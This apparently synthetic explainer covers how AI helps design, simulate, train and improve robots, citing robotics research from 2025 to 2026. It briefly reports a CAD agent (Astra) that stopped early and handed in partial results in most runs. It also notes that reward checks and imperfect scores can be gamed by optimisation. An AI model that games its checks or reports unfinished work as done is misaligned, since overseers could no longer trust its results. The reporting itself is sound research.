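# How AI designs, tests and improves robots for physical work

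## How a robot is designed, built, taught and improved

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings or its own state and acts physically on the world. The definition covers welding arms in car plants, self-driving cars, drones and humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people. Some robots work without artificial intelligence, including early robotic vacuum cleaners and surgical robots that a surgeon steers by remote control.

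AI can control a robot by turning sensor readings into movement. It can also take over parts of the engineering, such as proposing a design or working out from a video why the robot fell over. Both are part of a repeated cycle in which engineers design a robot, test it in software, build it, teach it a task, watch it fail and revise it. How soon robots can do more of the world's physical work depends largely on how quickly engineers can repeat this cycle and how much the robot improves each time.

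### The parts of the machine

*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) divides robot hardware into five systems: structure, actuation, power, computing and sensing. The structure, or frame, carries the load and sets the position of the joints. An actuator, or motor unit, moves each joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little torque (turning force), so most joints also need a reducer, precision gearing that reduces the motor's speed and increases its torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Load-bearing joints such as the thighs use planetary gearboxes, elbows often use cycloidal ones, and wrists and fingers use compact strain wave gears.

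Encoders measure the angle of each joint. Cameras and laser scanners sense the surroundings, force sensors detect contact, and a humanoid also needs accelerometers and gyroscopes to keep its balance. An arm ends in a many-jointed hand or a gripper, which is often just two fingers that close on an object. An onboard computer runs the control software, and a battery or a cable supplies the power.

Parts and costs vary widely between types of robot. By VerWey's figures, a fixed industrial arm has six or seven precise motors, runs on mains power and costs $20,000 to $150,000. A wheeled warehouse robot has two to four drive motors and costs $15,000 to $80,000. A humanoid needs 20 to 30 actuators or more, carries a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours and costs $50,000 to $500,000. None of them has a standard parts list, and the parts improve far more slowly than the software.

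### What a policy is and how a robot acquires one

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Traditionally, separate programs handle these steps, each at its own rate. On a small drone, one program might detect objects 30 times a second, another update a 3D map twice a second, a planner produce a new path ten times a second, and a flight controller correct the motors 200 times a second. Many newer systems replace some or all of these programs with a policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement.

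*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a grasping arm as its running example. The arm's policy is a neural network that receives camera images, joint angles, force readings and perhaps a written instruction, and outputs the next movement of the arm and gripper. The network learns how to do this from data, mostly through imitation learning or reinforcement learning, rather than following rules written by hand.

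In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot remotely while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a network, called the policy, to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. Small errors can compound. If the gripper drifts slightly to one side of the object, into a position that no demonstration covers, the policy may not have learned what to do there, and its next movement can take the gripper further off course. Engineers counter this by letting a person take over when the robot errs and adding the corrections to the training data. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the quality of the demonstrations limits the policy, and going beyond them requires a separate measure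 of performance.

Reinforcement learning supplies that measure. The robot tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else. Training shifts the network towards actions that receive more reward, so the robot can outperform any demonstration. But training takes many attempts. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable walk typically takes tens of millions of interactions. On a real two-legged robot, that would mean months of continuous operation, with people on hand to supervise it and set it back on its feet. Nearly all walking policies therefore begin training in a simulator, software that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move under given commands.

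For tasks that involve handling objects, developers increasingly start from a robot foundation model, a policy they pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks or robots. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks used one.

### The cycle, followed through one small robot

Robot development runs through requirement, design, simulation, build, training, trial, diagnosis and revision, then repeats. A small wheeled robot that must cross a step illustrates each stage. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on a problem of this kind. Coding agents are language models that write and run code, read the results and revise their work. The agents designed robots from snap-together bricks, gears and motors to cross ten obstacles, including a set of steps. The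 researchers then hand-built the designs that passed in simulation.

A requirement has to be specific enough to test, and "cross the step" is too vague. In *RoboBuilder*, the robot had to reach the goal within a time limit, stay upright there for five seconds, and use only parts from a stock of about 3,000 pieces.

The design fixes the body and the program that drives it. Wheel size is an obvious place to start, and elementary mechanics shows why. To lift a freely turning wheel of radius r over a step of height h, the rest of the robot must push the wheel's axle forward with a force

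F = W × √(h(2r − h)) / (r − h)

where W is the weight resting on that wheel. For a wheel of 30 mm radius, a 10 mm step takes a push of about 1.1 times the weight, and a 20 mm step takes about 2.8 times. As the step approaches the height of the axle, the force grows without limit. A designer can fit larger wheels, drive the front wheels so that they grip the edge and climb, or give up on wheels and use legs. Larger wheels demand more torque from the motor and change how long it must run, so it often pays to choose the body and its controller together, which engineers call co-design.

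A simulator then runs the candidate on a virtual copy of the course. On the easiest version of the steps, the four agents needed 8, 23, 27 and 28 simulated runs to reach a design that passed. To pass, a design also had to cope with both a start 1 mm off the line and commands that arrived 50 milliseconds late. Simulated runs take few resources, but their results can be misleading. If the real tyres slip under a force that the simulated tyres could deliver, a robot that climbed the steps in simulation will stall at the edge. This difference between simulated and real behaviour is called the reality gap.

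Building is slower. The median passing design in *RoboBuilder* has 114 pieces and takes about 80 minutes to assemble at the researchers' measured pace of 43 seconds per piece.

These robots were not trained, because each ran a fixed list of timed motor commands and had no sensors to correct it. A version with a camera and a policy would need training. The policy might earn reward for progress towards the goal and lose some for tilting. Training in simulation can happen before the robot is built, and it has become quick. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor and ran their policies on real humanoids. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut the training of a humanoid walking policy to 46 seconds on four larger processors, so far only in simulation.

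A trial is one attempt at the task by a real or simulated robot. Nehme and colleagues gave each robot up to three filmed trials on the real course. Two of the four designs for the easiest steps made it across.

To diagnose a failure, an engineer or an agent has to find when the real run departs from the simulated one, identify the part involved, and decide whether the fault is in the design, the simulator or the assembly. In an early round of *RoboBuilder* tests, a stack of parts holding the battery peeled off its studs on the steps. The simulator didn't model peeling joints, so the agent in charge of it added a model of them.

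Revision can change any earlier stage. For a wheeled robot stuck at the edge, it might mean bigger wheels, a lower friction value in the simulator or a different motor program. After two robots failed to cross the step, the agents that designed them received the videos and revised the designs, and one of the two new versions crossed. Seo and colleagues describe the same process for walking robots, in which they train a policy in simulation, run it on hardware, correct the simulator where the results don't match, and retrain, repeating these steps until the policy is reliable.

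### Three loops that run at different speeds

News about robots often confuses three separate loops. The policy loop keeps the body fixed and improves the policy, the program that controls it. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automated this loop on real two-armed robots, using coding agents that reset the scene, ran a policy, verified the outcome and refined the training code. The body loop changes the machine, as in *RoboBuilder*, and usually its controller too. The production loop makes more copies of the robot without changing its design.

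| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A robot or its simulated twin, a task, demonstrations or a reward, a way to reset | A better policy | 46 seconds in simulation for Bohlinger and Peters; about 40 minutes to five hours on real arms for Xiao and colleagues |
| Body | A requirement, available parts, a simulator, records of past failures | A new design and its controller | Nearly two hours to build and test one brick robot for Nehme and colleagues, after the design work |
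| Production | A finished design, components, factories, workers | More robots | For a new factory, 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, as Denain and Rivière estimate |

Ready-made bricks make the body loop easier than usual, because nobody has to order or machine a part. The loops also depend on one another. Each turn of the body loop usually includes at least one run of the policy loop, because the new body needs a new or retrained policy. A production line works best once the design has largely stopped changing.

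Speed in one loop is weak evidence of speed in the others. Knowing that a policy trains in 46 seconds doesn't tell us how long an engineer would need to replace a weak knee joint. Production can also grow faster than the robots' usefulness. Denain and Rivière estimate that yearly humanoid production reached about 16,000 in 2025 and was doubling every six months, although most of those robots could do little productive work and buyers wanted them mainly for research or marketing. Higher production may still help later, because unit costs tend to fall with each doubling of cumulative production (the experience curve), and capable robots could eventually help staff the factories.

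### Why a physical trial differs from a software test

Coding agents became capable software engineers by running tests and reading the failures. Nehme and colleagues point out that these tests take seconds and give an exact result, whereas a real test of one of their robots took hours.

A person or a sensor has to detect the outcome of each physical trial. An automatic check can miss anything its sensors do not measure, so it may count a light touch as a firm grasp. If training rewards that mistake, the robot will repeat it on real hardware, a risk that Luo and colleagues stress. For a task in *ENPIRE* that involved threading a zip tie, the automatic check combined two camera views to guard against false positives. Even a correct "failed" result does not show whether the gripper arrived at the wrong angle or the object slipped.

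After each trial, a person or the robot must also reset the scene to a usable starting state, for example by picking up a dropped part. A software test can avoid this by starting from a fresh process. The agents in *ENPIRE* wrote reset routines with human feedback. For delicate tasks, the routines returned the robot to the start of the hardest phase, such as inserting a pin, to concentrate practice there. In *RoboBuilder*, people did the resets, which took about 30 minutes per robot and course, including repairs and filming.

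Conditions also change between trials. Xiao and colleagues asked three coding agents to make a robot push a T-shaped block onto a target. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed with a real block, whose friction and movement varied between trials and between robots. Because of this variation, a handful of successes is weak evidence that a policy is reliable. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of succeeding in all of ten independent trials. Over longer runs, grippers wear and calibration drifts, so the robot itself changes slightly during testing.

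An engineer can restore last week's policy in moments, but that does not mend a cracked part or a crushed object. Reinforcement learning increases the risk of damage because it tries unfamiliar actions, some of which may be dangerous to the robot or to people nearby. Xiao and colleagues set hard limits on how their robot arms could move and counted any breach as a failed trial. These risks are the main reason to screen candidates in simulation first, and they mean that a revision has to improve performance within few real trials.

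### Why economists care about the speed of the cycle

Most industrial robots today follow a script or a remote operator. Rivière and Denain give the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Such a robot pays for itself when engineers can arrange the workplace around it and the task stays the same for years. Much manual work meets neither condition because the objects and layout keep changing. Automating that work requires either transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, or development cheap enough for a firm to repeat for each new job. Both require better policies and better bodies, and how fast these improve directly affects forecasts of output, wages and labour shortages.

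People disagree about how large those gains would be. Rivière and Denain describe one view, that manufacturing has already split into specialised tasks for narrow machines and cognitive tasks for people, leaving few jobs that could be automated just by making robots more dexterous. On the other hand, small firms that cannot justify a custom assembly line could use cheaper and more general robots. The largest gains may be in construction. The United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled building workers, and productivity in the industry has barely grown in decades, but building sites change constantly, which makes them poorly suited to scripted machines.

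## Proposing a design by search, optimisation or language model

Engineers still design most robot hardware by hand. Software can do part of that work by breeding new bodies from earlier ones, adjusting dimensions to improve performance, picking parts from catalogues under engineering rules, or generating a complete design with a language model. All of these methods share a difficulty, because a body's performance depends on the policy that controls it, and finding a good policy takes time.

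### Choosing a body and its controller together

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, describe co-design as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Write b for a body, π for a policy, and R(b, π) for how well the robot performs with that body and that policy. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a given body:

π*(b) = the π that maximises R(b, π)

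The outer problem is to find the body that performs best when it has its own best policy:

b* = the b that maximises R(b, π*(b))

Practical constraints also limit the choice of b. The parts must be on sale, their total cost must fit the budget, and the robot must be light enough for its motors to move.

A fair comparison of robot bodies uses a control policy suited to each one, because a long-legged robot may fall over under a policy trained on short legs but perform better than the short-legged robot once it has its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of a simulated two-legged walker whose body is described by eight numbers, the width and height of each of its four leg segments. In the outer loop, a genetic algorithm proposes new sets of eight numbers. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning trains a policy for each walker, and the distance the walker covers is its body's score.

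Each candidate takes a lot of computing time because the inner loop must train a policy for each new body, which often takes days for a complex task. A modest search with 20 generations of 50 bodies needs 1,000 training runs. If each run took the 15 minutes that Seo and colleagues needed for a humanoid walking policy, the search would take more than ten days on one graphics processor. At 46 seconds each, the fastest time in the previous section, it would take about 13 hours on four larger processors. At a day each, it would take nearly three years. Nested search is now practical for walking in simulation, but much less so for tasks that a robot learns slowly.

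Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the training needed to evaluate each design, the simplest of which is to skip it. Debnath and Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, scored simulated legged bodies by how far they moved when their joints followed a fixed rhythmic signal. They also trained policies for 31 bodies, and the rankings with and without training had a correlation of only 0.355, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A search that relied on the score without training would often prefer the wrong body. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) reports that the training protocol also changes which bodies appear optimal.

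Another shortcut is to predict performance from the bodies already tested. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to those results and picks the next body to test because the model predicts it will perform well or because its performance is uncertain. This suits problems with few design variables and slow or expensive tests. Wang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained one policy in simulation and then used Bayesian optimisation to choose the springs for a real four-legged robot.

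A new body can also inherit the old body's policy. *LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts training each new design from the policy of the best robot so far. It gives the existing robot the same amount of extra training, so a new design is chosen only if it performs better after both have trained further. Across five simulated movement tasks, LACE-CRAFT scored 6.4% to 91.9% higher than Debate2Create, an earlier method that trains each policy from scratch. Both methods trained 30 new designs, although LACE-CRAFT also used four further training runs. The old policy fits a new body only if the body has the same joints, in the same order, with the same sensor readings, which rules out changes such as adding a leg.

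Optimising a robot's body along with its controller is not always worth the extra effort. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free*, compared two searches on a simulated two-joint arm. One changed the lengths of the arm's links along with the controller, and the other changed only the controller. Co-design helped most when the target lay near an obstacle or at the edge of the arm's reach. In open space, optimising the controller alone did about as well. A test on such a simple arm doesn't establish that the same is true for a humanoid, but it suggests improving the controller first when the existing body can already reach everything it needs to.

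### Evolutionary search and design grammars

Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, scores them, drops the worst, and makes new candidates by altering or recombining the best. In 1994 Karl Sims used it to evolve the bodies and neural controllers of virtual creatures together. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used it to design robots that they then built.

The method needs no equation relating a body to its performance, and it can add or remove limbs, so it is useful for choosing a robot's general shape early in design. The resulting shape depends on the test course. According to Wang and colleagues, searches on uneven ground tend to produce stable bodies with more limbs, while searches on flat ground tend to produce simpler ones. The main drawback is that the method often needs thousands of simulations per generation.

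Random changes also produce many bodies that make no mechanical sense. A design grammar prevents this by building each body from a fixed set of rules, much as grammar restricts which strings of words form a sentence. The rules in Debnath and Choudhury's grammar include adding a torso, mounting a limb, inserting a joint and adding a segment to a limb. The robots have two to eight legs of one to three segments each, and the rule for mounting limbs spaces them around the torso.

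Every body from this grammar was structurally legal, compared with 0% to 82% from methods that edited designs without it. The difference grew when the researchers tightened the requirements so that very few bodies could meet them. Coordinated limb placement then kept 95% of edited designs feasible, while none of 6,000 random draws of unstructured parameters produced a feasible design.

The grammar did not lead to clearly better robots, though. Debnath and Choudhury compared 30 search methods, and their own had the best average rank but was statistically indistinguishable from several general-purpose optimisers. All 30 methods drew their bodies from the same grammar, so the comparison shows only that a specialised search added little once the grammar had removed the illegal bodies. A body that the grammar allows may still be unable to walk. Grammars are most useful when engineers know which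 assemblies make sense but not which one is best.

### Following a gradient

Once a team has settled on a general shape, it still has to choose lengths, masses, spring stiffnesses and other continuous quantities. Gradient-based design adjusts all of them at once. It uses a differentiable simulator, which computes both the robot's next state and how that state would change if any input changed slightly. If s is the robot's state, a its action and F the simulator's rule for one time step, then

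s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t), b)

Let L be a loss, a number that measures how badly the run went, such as the distance by which the robot fell short of its goal. By the chain rule, the effect of the body on the loss is a sum over all the time steps:

∂L/∂b = Σ (∂L/∂s(t+1)) × (∂F/∂b)

The first factor is how much the final loss depends on the state after step t, and the second is how much the body affected that state. If the sum for shin length is negative, a slightly longer shin would reduce the loss, so the optimiser lengthens it a little and runs the simulation again. One run gives the slope for every dimension, whereas testing them separately would take at least one run each. But a slope describes only small changes, so the optimiser can use it to adjust the length of a leg but not to decide whether to add another leg or swap one catalogue motor for another.

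In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) obtain the gradient from a neural network instead of the simulator. They first train one policy to control many different bodies, together with a value function. The value function is a network that takes the robot's state and a description of its body and predicts how much reward the policy will earn. They then freeze both networks and change the body description in the direction that raises the predicted reward. The same networks can improve many designs without repeating the compute-intensive training for each one. The largest version covered 50 legged robots and more than 1,100 adjustable quantities, including masses, joint limits and motor strength.

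In one simulated test, researchers scrambled the parameters of a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a six-legged robot, then ran the search from ten bad starting designs for each. The resulting designs performed nearly as well as the original robots, and sometimes better. However, the method penalises designs that move far from a reference body, which in this test was the original robot. That penalty may explain some of the recovery, so the test is weaker evidence of inventive design.

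Without the penalty, the search often moved towards bodies for which the network predicted high reward but which performed terribly in simulation. The network had been trained on few bodies like these, and its predictions for them were unreliable. Any search that optimises hard against an imperfect score runs this risk, because it tends to find designs that the score overrates.

### Choosing real parts from a catalogue

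Much of robot design is choosing parts already on the market. Constraint programming treats this as a search over catalogues. The engineer writes rules, such as "the battery voltage must lie within the motor's range", and goals, such as low cost. A solver then finds combinations of parts that satisfy every rule. When the goals conflict, it returns designs that can't improve on one goal without doing worse on another. The method suits robots whose physics is well understood, but it needs an expert to write the rules.

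In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) asked whether a language model could replace either the solver or the expert. They used two small robots, a quadcopter (a drone with four propellers) and a wheeled robot that follows a line on the floor. The quadcopter had eight types of part and over 77 billion combinations, and the wheeled robot had seven types of part and over 21 trillion combinations.

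In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the parts directly. The researchers gave it the catalogues and the requirements, and told it to minimise cost, maximise speed or maximise payload. They ran each goal five times for each robot, which gave 30 designs. They could not verify that any of the designs was feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one rule, and the other seven lacked the catalogue data needed for a full check. The quadcopters failed mainly on the power ratings of the motors and of the electronic speed controllers that feed them. The wheeled robots had more varied problems, with motors, electrical supply, battery life and payload.

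Many of the chosen quadcopter motors had no listed continuous power, which is the power a motor can sustain. Peak power can't replace this figure, because a motor that can deliver 100 W for a few seconds may overheat if it does so for ten minutes.

A worked example shows how tightly the choices depend on one another. The quadcopter model computes the electrical power needed to hover as

P = (mg)^(3/2) / (η√(2ρA))

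where m is the total mass, g is 9.81 m/s², ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), A is the total area that the propellers sweep, and η is an efficiency, which the researchers set at 0.55. Take a quadcopter that weighs 1 kg including its load and has four 5-inch propellers, each with a radius of 0.0635 m.

- The swept area is A = 4π × 0.0635² ≈ 0.0507 m².
- The weight is 9.81 N, and 9.81^(3/2) ≈ 30.7.
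- The square root is √(2 × 1.225 × 0.0507) ≈ 0.352.
- The hover power is therefore about 158 W, or 40 W for each motor.

The model adds 5 W for the electronics, which brings the total to about 163 W. Ten minutes of hovering, the minimum the model requires, uses about 27 watt-hours. The model counts only 80% of a battery's listed energy as usable, so the quadcopter needs a battery of about 34 watt-hours.

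Changing one part changes the requirements for the others, so an apparent improvement can make the whole design infeasible. A larger battery adds mass, and the motors then need more power for the whole flight, because power rises as mass^(3/2). Six-inch propellers would cut the hover power to about 132 W at the same total mass, but the model's clearance rule would then require a frame of about 240 mm between diagonally opposite motors, up from 200 mm. A larger frame usually weighs more and has more drag.

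In their second experiment, Wilhelm and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the rules and a solver choose the parts. GPT-5.5 received the requirements, an example of a finished model, and a list of the properties in the catalogues, including how often each one had been filled in. It drafted equations, compatibility rules and goals. An engineer reviewed the draft, asked for corrections, and added information that no catalogue contains, such as measured friction. The finished models had 34 constraints for the quadcopter and 61 for the wheeled robot. A commercial solver from IBM then found the optimal trade-offs.

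The solver guarantees that its designs satisfy the model, but the model may be wrong. The researchers therefore compared their GPT-5.5-assisted model of the wheeled robot with one that an expert had written independently. Of the 69 optimal designs from the expert's model, 29 (42%) satisfied every rule in the GPT-5.5-assisted model, and another six passed every rule for which the catalogue had data. Of the 34 designs from the GPT-5.5-assisted model, 7 (21%) satisfied the expert's rules.

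Battery life was the largest source of disagreement. The expert counted all of a battery's listed energy as usable, while the other model subtracted losses and an unusable remainder. In the quadcopter example, the expert's convention would reduce the required battery from 34 to 27 watt-hours, so a 30 watt-hour battery would pass only under that convention. Optimal designs are especially sensitive to such differences because a solver that minimises cost or weight leaves little spare capacity.

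The same problem affects the 0 out of 30 result. The researchers judged feasibility with their own finished models, which GPT-5.5 had not seen when it chose the parts, so some of the rejected robots might work if built. But disagreement between reasonable models probably doesn't explain the whole result. For the wheeled robot, 42% of the expert model's designs passed the same test, while none of GPT-5.5's 15 direct choices did.

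The engineer's review also made a large difference. An early version of the wheeled-robot model produced 43 supposedly optimal designs. Under the finished model, 19 of them broke a rule, and better designs existed for the other 24. GPT-5.5 could draft the equations, but a team that ran the solver on the first draft without review would have chosen worse robots.

### Asking a language model for a whole body

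Catalogue selection assumes that the robot's general layout is already fixed, but language models can also propose the layout. In some systems, they suggest deliberate edits within an evolutionary search, in place of random mutations. In LACE-CRAFT, one model role diagnoses the current robot's weaknesses from replays and measurements, a second edits the body, and a third rewrites the training reward. The second and third review each other's drafts, and a fourth combines the drafts into six candidates per round. The system keeps one candidate based on its performance in simulation. Wen and colleagues also built one walking robot from a generated shape, following the approach of the earlier system Text2Robot.

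*RobotDesignGPT* (Sontakke, Kumar and Ha, 2026) starts with a word, such as "penguin", and usually a picture. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lists the body parts and how they connect, then gives each one a shape and a joint. When the researchers asked it for the exact position of a joint, the parts often overlapped or had gaps between them. They now ask only for a direction, and ordinary code places the joint where a line in that direction leaves the parent part. GPT-4o then compares an image of the result with the reference picture and corrects the proportions.

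The system produced 20 animal-like robots, with an average of 2.15 rounds of human feedback each. Forty-four people rated a sample of them on how closely they resembled the real animals, and the average score was 2.93 out of 5. A motion planner also found plausible gaits for a kangaroo, an ostrich and a dog. These results do not show that motors of a realistic size could move the robots, so the designs are best seen as starting shapes for an engineer or an optimiser.

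Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, tested whether robots designed by their system, AID-SR, could do anything useful. AID-SR designs continuum robots, which have flexible backbones that bend when motors pull on tendons. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for a complete simulation file in one step, almost none of the files worked. Some contained invalid code, and others described robots that collapsed or flew apart as soon as the simulation started.

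AID-SR splits the design work among several agents, all running GPT-5. One proposes concepts and another writes the simulation file. The simulator loads the robot and drives each actuator, and diagnostic rules check for problems such as self-collision or an actuator that has no effect. Other agents place the robot in its task scene and judge whether the design makes sense. If a check fails, the design goes back for revision, up to eight times. A finished design costs $0.73 and takes about nine minutes on average, not counting policy training.

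The researchers generated 15 designs for each of 14 tasks. Of these, 96.2% passed the feasibility check, but only 26.7% could do their task after reinforcement learning. Success varied greatly by task. About 79% of the designs for pushing a button succeeded, compared with 47% for crossing flat ground, 7% for opening drawers and none for brushing a wall with controlled force.

The nested problem applies here too, because every robot received the same basic training, with a general reward that ignored its shape. Some capable bodies may therefore have failed because of poor policies. AID-SR also gives its agents no feedback about task performance, so they can repair a robot that falls apart but can't detect that a stable one is unable to open the drawer.

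Chen and colleagues 3D-printed and assembled three of the best grasping and catching designs, and all three did their tasks in the real world. This shows that some of the designs can be built, although the researchers chose them from the successful ones and all three tasks had large bases with room for the motors.

### Designing mechanisms with moving parts

A robot that works in simulation still needs detailed designs for parts such as hinges, latches and gears before a workshop can build it. Engineers draw these in computer-aided design (CAD) software. Language models have been able to write CAD files for static objects for some time, but moving assemblies are harder because their parts must push, slide and lock together correctly.

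Adler, Russo and Cafarella (2026), in *Agent-Aided Design for Dynamic CAD Models*, tested their agent on a pair of scissors because earlier agents could draw the blades but not the hinge between them. Their agent designed scissors that open and close after 20 rounds of revision, which took 4.14 hours and cost $15.85. It could use only box-shaped parts and hinge joints. The checks covered whether the parts fitted together and the result looked like the photographs, so they don't show whether the scissors would cut.

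A few months later, *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether mechanisms designed by AI work. Its benchmark has 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, winches, locks, a robot-style gripper and a mechanical alarm clock. Each request describes what the mechanism must do and leaves the design open. One agent writes the CAD model, and a second adapts a fixed test to it by identifying, for example, which handle to turn and where to attach the load. A physics simulation then runs the whole sequence of operations. The first agent has three hours to revise its design.

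With one attempt per task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 32 of the 46 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 22, xAI's Grok 4.6 19 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 14. All four did well on simple mechanisms, but of the 15 most complex, Fable solved five, Astra one and the other two none. All four did worst on tasks that depended heavily on contact, such as those where parts catch, release or rely on friction. Grok solved 36 tasks when it had up to eight attempts at each and could read the records of earlier attempts.

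These results are much stronger evidence than a single pair of scissors, but they come mainly from simulation. To save time, the simulator can represent a pair of gears by an equation instead of computing the contact between individual teeth. Zhang and colleagues printed and assembled several prototypes, including a two-digit counter and a timer, as examples rather than to measure a success rate.

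### Why plausible designs fail

Most of the failed designs contained sensible parts but failed because of how the parts worked together, or how one operation affected the next. GPT-5.5 chose real motors and speed controllers, but their power ratings did not match. Astra designed an alarm clock and tested its timekeeping for ten simulated minutes, then tested the striker separately. It never tested the full sequence of setting, ringing and stopping the alarm, and the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever in the finished clock.

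Fable's gripper failed in a similar way. It held an object the first time, but the object tipped over when released. At the second attempt the jaws closed on empty space, and the measured grip force was zero, against a required 10 newtons. Fable enlarged the contact pads and the support under the object, and lowered the input force. The second grip then reached 14.4 newtons, and the design passed every check.

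That repair was possible because the test covered repeated use and returned measurements. Zhang and colleagues measured the value of such feedback by giving two of the models different amounts of help:

| Help during design | Tasks solved by Astra (of 46) | Tasks solved by Grok (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| A simulator, with tests of the agent's own choice | 8 | 10 |
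| Tests of every required function, but only pass or fail results | 0 | 8 |
| Tests of every required function, with measurements and diagnoses | 22 | 19 |

Astra scored zero partly because it stopped early, handing in partial results in 43 of the 46 runs. Even so, both models did far better when they were given feedback on what had failed and by how much. Images mattered much less. Astra still solved 20 tasks and Grok 18 when the design agent couldn't see pictures of its work. AID-SR also depended on physical tests, producing no valid designs without the simulator's stability check.

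Simulating designs to get this feedback took up 75% to 85% of the recorded tool time in the CAD experiments. The feedback also corrects only the faults that the test includes. Some of AID-SR's successful robots had tendons that passed through other parts of the body, or motors more powerful for their size than almost any that exist. The simulator allowed both, so its feedback did not steer the agents or the training away from them. Chen and colleagues conclude that future versions need stricter models of motors and tendons.

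## Testing a design in simulation

The core of a robot simulator is a physics engine, software that computes how bodies move under forces and what happens when they touch. Its results largely determine which designs a team builds. Errors in those results can lead the team to discard a good design without ever learning it was good, or to build one that doesn't work.

### What a physics engine computes in one time step

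A physics engine moves the robot forward in steps of a few milliseconds. In each step it does roughly the following:

1. It turns the policy's command into torques at the joints. Many policies output a target angle, and a simple rule then sets the torque to P × (target angle − actual angle) − D × (joint speed), where P and D are fixed numbers.
2. It finds which objects are touching. To save time, most engines replace detailed shapes with simpler ones, such as boxes and spheres.
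3. It solves for the contact forces. Surfaces can push each other apart but can't pull together. Friction resists sliding with a force of up to μN, where N is the force pressing the surfaces together and μ is the friction coefficient. A joint limit works like a contact, with a force that appears only when the joint reaches the end of its travel.
4. It updates the speeds and then the positions:

v(new) = v + Δt × M⁻¹ × (sum of all forces)

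q(new) = q + Δt × v(new)

Here q is the list of joint positions, v their speeds, Δt the length of the step, and M the mass matrix, which describes how hard each joint is to accelerate.

Contact is usually the least reliable part of a simulation, because a small error can change the outcome completely. Suppose a gripper pushes a 1 kg box across a table with a force of 4 newtons. If the simulation sets the coefficient of friction, μ, to 0.5, friction can resist up to 4.9 newtons and the simulated box stays still. If μ is really 0.35, friction can resist only 3.4 newtons, and the real box slides about 28 cm in the first second. Errors also accumulate, because each time step begins from the result of the one before, and one second of motion takes 500 steps of 2 milliseconds.

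### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

A walking robot touches the world mainly with its feet, on ground that barely moves. The simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body accurately, and engineers can measure that body. If a foot slips a little, the policy can correct the error on the next step. Many walking policies also work without cameras, so the simulated scene doesn't need to look real.

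Handling objects has none of these advantages. The outcome depends on the shape, weight and friction of things the engineer may never have measured, and a policy that drops a cup cannot recover. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay by a robotics researcher, points out that a real block-stacking test requires only some blocks, while a simulated one also requires correct masses, friction and contact settings.

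The policy usually needs cameras too. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran robot arms with real physics but simulated camera images, and concluded that differences in the images were the main reason policies behaved differently in their simulator than in reality. Their tasks used rigid objects, and they describe soft objects and complex contact as still difficult to simulate.

### What simulators commonly get wrong

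*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the causes of the reality gap. The table lists the main ones for robot design.

| Source of error | What simulators usually assume | What happens on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | A fixed coefficient | Friction varies with speed, and contacts switch between sticking and slipping |
| Flex | Rigid links and frames | Parts bend and vibrate under load |
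| Backlash | Gears that mesh perfectly | Slack between the teeth lets a joint move before the motor takes hold |
| Heat | Motors that always perform the same | Motors, sensors and batteries change as they warm up |
| Battery | Constant voltage | Voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the available torque |
| Delay | Commands that take effect at once | Electronics, filters and communication all add delay |
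| Cables and cloth | Rigid objects | They sag, fold and snag |
| Sensor noise | Random errors of a fixed size | Errors depend on distance, lighting, surface and motion, and persist between readings |

Several of these errors occur together in the actuator. A common approximation is that a motor's torque equals its current times a constant. According to *NeuralActuator* (2026), this becomes unreliable on cheap servo motors because of friction, backlash, heat and hysteresis (the torque depends on the motor's recent motion as well as the present command).

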